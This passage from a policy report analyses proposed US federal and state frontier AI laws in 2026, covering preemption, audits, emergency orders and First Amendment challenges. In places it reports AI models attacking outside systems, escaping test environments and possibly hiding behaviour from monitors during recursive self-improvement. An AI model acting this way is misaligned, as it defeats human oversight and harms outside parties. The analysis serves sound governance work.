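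Most of the criticism was about preemption. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, but that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that this would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

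### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which developed the draft's frontier AI part into a separate bill. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
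| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would reach some laboratories sooner than the state laws do. A company with $20 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending each year would total $60 million and $1.2 billion over three years, so the bill would treat it as large. In California, it would have only a smaller developer's duties. A laboratory with no sales would still avoid the bill's heavier duties, however much it spent, because a company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

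A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the state laws and adds cyber weapons. It therefore covers many of the human-directed cyberattacks that the state laws leave out.

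Its incident rules are also broader. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The 72-hour deadline would work much like New York's. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this rule, although the bill, like SB 53, does not define "loss of control".

**Audits and verification.** Each large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, but the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems, which the Illinois statute does not mention.

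Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It would have to disclose any important limits on its access. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Illinois has no comparable sanction for careless auditing. The company would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

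The verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brought $50 billion in benefits a year and had a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so the model could pass. Many people would reject those odds, especially if they would suffer the disaster while others enjoyed the benefits. Verifiers would also struggle to defend the 1% figure, because researchers have no agreed way to estimate it.

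**Emergency orders.** The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

- A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days.
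- A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding.
- The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court.

Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. No state law gives officials this power, which would extend even to unreleased models.

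The definition of the trigger is unclear. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable. The Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable route to disaster poses a present risk. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close. A court's choice between these readings would determine whether officials could act early or had to wait until harm was near.

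In some respects the bill was weaker than SB 53. Its ban on false statements covered only those a developer knowingly made in a transparency report, so a misleading blog post would not have violated it. The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their June draft, and the bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on the subjects it covered.

Some critics of the June draft still preferred the new text. In a statement in Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the auditing research group AVERI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions and narrower preemption. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and hold a committee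 vote in September. But by September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23.

### Stricter proposals after the break-ins

By September, senators were considering a duty of care, which California had rejected in 2024. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reported. The bill would also let a company challenge in court a government decision to block its model. The negotiators had not published the text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

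On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act.

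On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

They differ in how much they would require of a developer:

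- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need government approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.

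The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Under this provision, for example, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI without relying on ordinary negligence law.

Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The state laws contain no similar provisions.

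These limits would be hard to enforce. Officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and would have to decide how much oversight is meaningful when models write most of the code. The bill could still be useful if it led evaluators to notice when a company's staff no longer understood the work they were approving.

Jacobs said the bill would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards. Maloy's support makes the bill the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

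Lawmakers have also drafted narrower bills. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to send reports to the Commerce Secretary.

| Tool | The three state laws | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act, December draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public frameworks and reports; confidential incident reports | Information to the Energy Department on request | Similar to the states, with broader incident reports | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
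| Outside checking | Yearly compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 | Government testing | Compliance audits and licensed verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Binding safety standards | None | None at first | Minimum requirements for frameworks; verifiers weigh benefits against risks | Standards set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | None on safety grounds | No release unless the developer takes part in testing | Emergency orders of limited length | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

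### Who should run the tests?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have private organizations examine the companies, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. ARI argues that the government must begin the work because no independent market for it exists yet. In its view, officials could later transfer the work to approved private firms but should always keep the power to act themselves. Klobuchar likewise insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

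Private auditors may find it easier to match the salaries AI companies pay specialists. But government evaluators do not depend on developers for their income, and the government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. It makes sense to start with government testers for those dangers, even if private auditors check the rest.

AI companies have different preferences. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June blueprint would require evaluation before release but would not let the government block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than under existing law. Such a bill is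 hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call in June to go beyond transparency.

### Voluntary testing

CAISI already tests models, but only by agreement with their developers. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 the government added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

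These agreements let officials examine models before the public can use them, which no state law provides for. They now cover most of the leading American developers, including xAI, which did not take part in METR's 2026 pilot study. But no federal statute requires a developer to sign such an agreement, or to change or delay a model because of what the testers find.

The arrangement also depends on the White House. *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements shortly after posting it, while officials were working on an executive order. The order that followed gave CAISI no role.

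### How the White House came to control releases

Trump signed that order, which focused mainly on cybersecurity, on June 2, 2026. In April, according to Tom's Hardware, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also created a voluntary program in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

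An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final order also said it did not create mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that by August the White House had finished the program's framework but had not published it.

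In practice, the administration went further than the order. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for stronger AI laws, but Hashim and colleagues gave a similar account in December, writing that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Companies have a reason to cooperate even when the law doesn't require it. In May, sources told Axios that the leading laboratories wanted to work with the government partly to avoid harsher measures.

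The federal government has therefore been using the strongest of the four tools, the power to stop a model, without a statute governing it. This may have kept some dangerous models from the public, and officials could act much faster than Congress. But companies cannot prepare to meet criteria they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had fallen out of favor. A president could also abandon the power overnight, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty.

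The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have addressed part of this problem by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have had to give reasons, and companies could have appealed. The White House might still have informally pressed companies to delay a release.

A White House body called the SI Force recently gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If companies comply, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Congress has not required these audits, so a company that refused could challenge the government's authority to punish it.

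### One national rule or state laws now

Supporters of a single federal rule want to avoid requirements that differ from state to state. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and his cosponsor Scott Franklin said it would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

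The patchwork of state laws is still small for frontier developers, because a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest version of each rule. The argument against a patchwork will become stronger if more states pass laws and the requirements conflict, as California's and Illinois's rules on auditors' records may already do.

Other arguments for a federal law are stronger. Federal agencies can test models against classified information, negotiate with other governments, and pressure foreign developers in more ways than a state attorney general can. A power to halt a model would also work better at the federal level, because a company could respond to one state's order by moving the work elsewhere.

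None of this is a good reason for states to wait. Congress has had bills to consider since 2025 and has passed none. California's law has already shown that incident rules requiring death or injury miss serious events, and the July FRONTIER Act removed that condition from its rules on stolen weights and loss of control. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because they can try different approaches before Congress chooses one.

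State laws also provide some protection if federal policy changes. Two presidents have taken opposite positions on AI oversight since 2023, and the second has changed course during his term. A federal law that set minimum requirements and let states add to them would create national powers while keeping that protection. Some requirements would overlap, but the largest AI companies can afford the extra compliance work.

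### Before the new Congress

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter before January, when unfinished bills lapse and Democrats take control of both chambers. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so any federal law will probably need his support or that of many Republicans. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would begin only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary would get its emergency powers almost immediately. If Trump signed it at the end of June 2027, most measures would not take effect until the end of 2028.

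## Can Washington or the courts undo the state laws?

Congress could override the state frontier AI laws by statute, and courts could strike down parts of them, but neither had done so by early December 2026. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws through executive action, which has much less legal force than a statute. A bigger threat to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 is probably the argument that forcing companies to publish safety information violates their right to free speech. A federal appeals court is considering that argument in a case about a different California AI law.

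### Ceilings and floors

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it or that regulates a subject Congress has reserved to the federal government. Congress can make federal rules a ceiling, which bars states from imposing stricter ones, or a floor, which lets states add to them.

Suppose Congress required large developers to have a yearly safety audit but let them keep the report confidential. A developer that hired an auditor, sent the report to the Commerce Department and published nothing would comply with the federal law but violate Illinois's, which requires it to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If the federal law were a floor, meaning states could require more, the Illinois attorney general could still sue for up to $1 million. If it were a ceiling, Illinois couldn't enforce its publication requirement, and the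 public might never see the report.

A federal floor can still lead to disputes. If the federal auditor could also interview staff, which the Illinois statute does not mention, each law would be stricter on one point. A court that compared the laws rule by rule would make the developer meet both, but one that compared them as a whole might decide that the federal law was more protective and let it displace the Illinois audit.

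Representative Lori Trahan's November summary of the revised FRONTIER Act calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asked who would decide which laws are more protective. The bill would work better if it told courts to compare state and federal law rule by rule, because companies would otherwise have a reason to challenge any state law that was weaker in even one respect.

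### The attempts in Congress

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws came before any state had enacted one on frontier AI. In 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. A critical memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the moratorium's definition of an AI system covered "nearly everything a modern computer can do". On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress. SB 53 was still before the California legislature, so the moratorium could have blocked it before it took effect.

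*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) called the vote a clear rejection but described persistent pressure to move authority to Washington. Republicans circulated new preemption language in November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea, but Congress did not enact it.

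The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, was narrower. For three years, its Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override SB 315. This appears to conflict with Section 121, since SB 315 regulates companies that develop models, and Trahan's own office had said that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

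The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have preserved state laws on children's safety, businesses that use AI and the state's own purchases, along with "generally applicable" laws. In 17 months, the leading proposal had gone from a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI rules to a federal minimum that would let stricter state rules stand. Congress has not enacted any of these preemption proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

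The exception for generally applicable laws is unclear. Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. California's unfair competition law applies to every kind of business, so Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably survive a ceiling with this exception. But if Bonta argued that OpenAI had acted unlawfully by breaking SB 53, OpenAI could reply that the state was using a general law to enforce an AI rule that Congress had displaced.

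### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had failed to act. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband program's funding that is for purposes other than building networks.

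A president cannot repeal a state statute, because the Constitution gives supremacy to federal law and an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The president can withhold grants only as far as Congress allows, but a state that needs the money may give in before a court decides.

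In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which state laws like Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems, are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission were right about Colorado's law, its argument would apply poorly to the frontier laws. The law firm Akerman noted that SB 315, unlike Colorado's law, does not try to prescribe what developers' models should say or do.

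Executive pressure can still work without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law in April 2026, and the Justice Department also sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on giving people notice. Legislators had already amended the law before the suits, so the litigation may have been only one reason for replacing it. The White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, who have less reason to yield to such pressure.

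### Has anyone sued over the frontier laws?

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they are constitutional. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies often wait to sue until a law is about to take effect. xAI challenged another California law three days before it took effect. The New York law and the first Illinois duties begin on January 1, 2027, so a challenge to either could still come soon.

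### The objection about interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this power that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

xAI used it against Colorado. It argued that the law reached work done entirely outside the state, and noted that it was organized in Nevada, had its headquarters in California and had no Colorado offices, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The trade group NetChoice likewise objected that Colorado sought to regulate distant developers if their systems affected "a single Colorado resident". The replacement law arrived before a judge could decide whether they were right.

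The argument is weak against the frontier laws. They treat local and out-of-state companies alike, and California's applies to several of the state's own largest AI companies. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The Court refused to strike down a law just because it mostly affected conduct elsewhere. Publishing a safety framework also costs an AI company much less, relative to its revenue, than rebuilding barns costs a farmer.

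California's law is most open to legal challenge where it has no stated geographic limit. If the state tried to penalize a company over a model trained in Texas and never offered to Californians, a court might well block that use of the law and leave the rest in place. New York's narrower wording avoids this problem.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech, and making a company publish something is compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply. The result of a case often depends on which one the court chooses.

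| Test | Where courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that require a speaker to say something specific | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a Supreme Court case | Factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

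California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague and took its trade secrets. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. But the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim.

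xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on November 18. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws too. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, said the courts would probably side with the state. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the same brief, also thought xAI's chances were low. Both spoke in the summer, before the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California disclosure law.

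On November 9, a Ninth Circuit panel decided a case about two California climate disclosure laws. One, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies to report how climate change might affect their finances.

The panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require them to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because companies would have to rely on other firms' data or on estimates. It found that the financial-risk law probably failed as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel distinguished factual reports about past emissions from both predictions about uncertain future conditions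 and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The ruling is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has not yet decided the merits and that either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

The panel did not discuss AI, but the same distinction applies to SB 53's requirements. Reporting that a model escaped its test environment on a certain date is like reporting past emissions. So is stating which safety tests a company ran and what they found. These duties would probably survive a similar challenge.

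Summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. A company has to predict how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, as the state defines it, and experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. The company could argue that its predictions are the kind of opinion the panel protected. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children.

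The frontier AI framework falls in between. It includes judgments about acceptable risk, but the state mainly asks the company to describe its own practices. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content-moderation policies, which closely resemble the framework. California can also argue that customers need to know how a developer controls the risks of a product they are buying, and that preventing mass deaths is a more compelling aim than informing investors. The framework requirement seems more likely than not to survive, though the November ruling made this less certain.

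Akerman compared SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison helps the states less than it did before November, because the climate law the panel rejected also required companies to describe financial risks.

If a court struck down the framework requirement, other requirements would weaken too. The duty to follow a published framework means little if a company need not publish one, and the Illinois audit would cover much less. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but companies there would cite it.

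The financial-risk law failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. By the panel's reasoning, a state might more easily defend a rule that developers must contain dangerous models during tests than a rule that they must publish their opinions about the danger, even though disclosure seems the milder option. AI companies could answer with NetChoice's argument that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgment, but that argument is much less persuasive for a rule about securing a test environment than for one about what a chatbot may say.

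### How different are the state rules?

The White House and some companies say developers cannot work efficiently under different rules in each state. The administration's March 2026 framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In its suit against Colorado, xAI complained of "a patchwork across the country" that could hamper innovation and deter competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which opposes overriding the states' AI laws, accepted that federal preemption could in principle make rules more consistent and simplify compliance.

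The complaint is partly valid for AI laws in general, because states have taken different approaches to hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes. It is much weaker for the three frontier laws, which use the same computing threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. Most of their remaining differences are simple to resolve.

| Subject | Main difference | How one company could comply |
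|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York requires more detail | Write one framework to New York's standard |
| Incident reports | California allows 15 days, New York 72 hours | Report to both within 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal risk | Each state has its own recipient | Send the same summary to each office |
| Outside audit | Only Illinois requires one | Hire one auditor each year |
| Disclosure statement and fee | New York and Illinois require them | File two statements and pay two bills |

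A company can follow a stricter rule in one state without breaking another state's law, though this adds to its costs. Contradictory requirements, such as the possible conflict over auditors' records, would be more serious, but legislators can fix them by amending the laws.

For now, the companies' least predictable requirement comes from Washington, where officials have held back models on criteria they have not published.

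### How the state laws make room for federal rules

California's legislators planned for some overlap with federal law by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. If Congress enacted the incident rules in the July FRONTIER Act, the office could let a company report once, to the Commerce Department. The provision does not cover frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal risk. New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to use its power to write rules to do something similar.

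A developer's framework must cover its use of national and international standards, so the developer could also write a federal testing standard into it. California could then penalize the developer for not following that standard. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, which avoids a different conflict, in which a state would be judging how the military uses a model.

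States could go further by accepting any document prepared under federal rules at least as strict as their own. A company could then give every government the same framework and reports, which would remove most of the duplication it complains about. The states would still decide whether the federal rules were strict enough, and could enforce their own rules again if Congress or a later president weakened the federal ones.

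## What powers do the laws lack, and what would the next bills add?

The three state laws do not let officials set a minimum safety standard, require approval before a company trains or releases a model, order a company to stop a dangerous model, or limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. California is now considering several of these powers. Governor Newsom asked for proposals in September 2026, his administration published them in November, and lawmakers introduced bills on December 7. None of these bills is law. The legislature does not begin work in earnest until January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

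### Four missing powers

SB 53 does not prescribe particular safety standards, as the California State Assembly's analysis noted. Legislators left them out because experts had not agreed which tests were good enough, and because a bill with stricter duties had just failed. The omission matters most for biological weapons, because if four companies block dangerous questions about pathogens and a fifth does not, an attacker will use the fifth company's model.

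California has never come close to requiring state approval for a model. Even SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, left the developer to judge the risk first. An approval system needs officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and it delays safe models while they decide. But approval is the only one of these powers that requires someone outside the company to check before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. Officials can't test a model before it is trained, but they could check that the company can contain it.

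Without the power to stop a model, the state is slow to respond when a developer loses control of one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected to copying the law nationally partly because it "lacks emergency response". SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but SB 53 does not. Attorney General Rob Bonta can ask a judge for an urgent order under other laws, but getting one might take days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days, and Bonta sued four months later. Legislators had some reason to be cautious, because an official could mistakenly shut down a model that hospitals and businesses rely on, or shut one down to punish a company the governor disliked.

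A limit on using AI to build its successors, meant to address the risk of recursive self-improvement, was barely on the political agenda when California wrote SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that a bill of this kind would have been far outside the range of acceptable ideas even a year earlier.

### How AI could speed up its own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do the work of an AI research team, which thinks of a change to a model, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. Once they can do all of this, each better model can speed up work on the next one.

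Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The next model would take six months, the one after that three, and the fourth six weeks, so the company would have built four generations in less than two years. Real research would not speed up so regularly, because experiments need chips and time to run no matter how quickly a model can design them. Several proposals try to limit computing power because experiments depend on it.

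The pace is dangerous because people may not have time to find a fault in one model before that model has helped build the next. A model that hides its behavior from monitors might train a successor that hides it better, and staff who no longer understood the research would struggle to notice. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote one of the December bills, fears growth in capabilities that "would blow through our ability to control it" (The San Francisco Focal, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026).

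Rules triggered by a public release do not cover most of this process. A company might finish a model in January and use it only for its own research. With the model's help, it could build a better one by April and a third by July, then release the third in August. Under SB 53, the public would get one transparency report, in August, about the third model. State officials would receive quarterly summaries of any risk assessments the company made of its internal use, but they would have no power to act on them.

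How soon this could happen is uncertain. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give median forecasts in 2027, the earliest in May, for AI that surpasses human AI researchers. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and favor slowing AI development. If their forecasts are ten years too early, a law requiring companies to report on automated research would have done little harm, but a cap on research would have done a great deal. A legislator who doubts the forecasts therefore has good reason to support the reporting law and hesitate over the cap.

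### Newsom's order and the November report

Newsom signed his order on September 18, 2026. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the order followed the summer's break-ins and a public panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders had just endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down development. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

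The order imposed no duties on AI companies. It gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes in the law, including outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, saying the state needed better evidence. By September, the state had several documented cases of models attacking outside systems.

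The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, among them Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards, and companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
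- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

A baseline standard raises the same difficulty as SB 1047's duty of care, because researchers still cannot reliably measure catastrophic risk. The state could start with precautions that an inspector could check without such a measurement. For example, it could require a company to disconnect hacking tests from the internet and to keep logs that the models cannot alter.

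The report left other choices to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised it but noted that it did not settle who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. Bullock's comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collects only favorable reactions and so does not show how much opposition the recommendations will face. In the same collection, the auditing group AVERI agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to classify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI also urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, because "frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar".

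Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. His statement did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, the most contentious recommendation.

### AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor, and Bonta is a sponsor. The table draws on Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and Mowshowitz's reading of the text.

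| Subject | SB 53 now | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Risk assessment | The company describes its own approach | Required before internal use and before release |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not listed as a catastrophic risk | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
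| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent danger to life |
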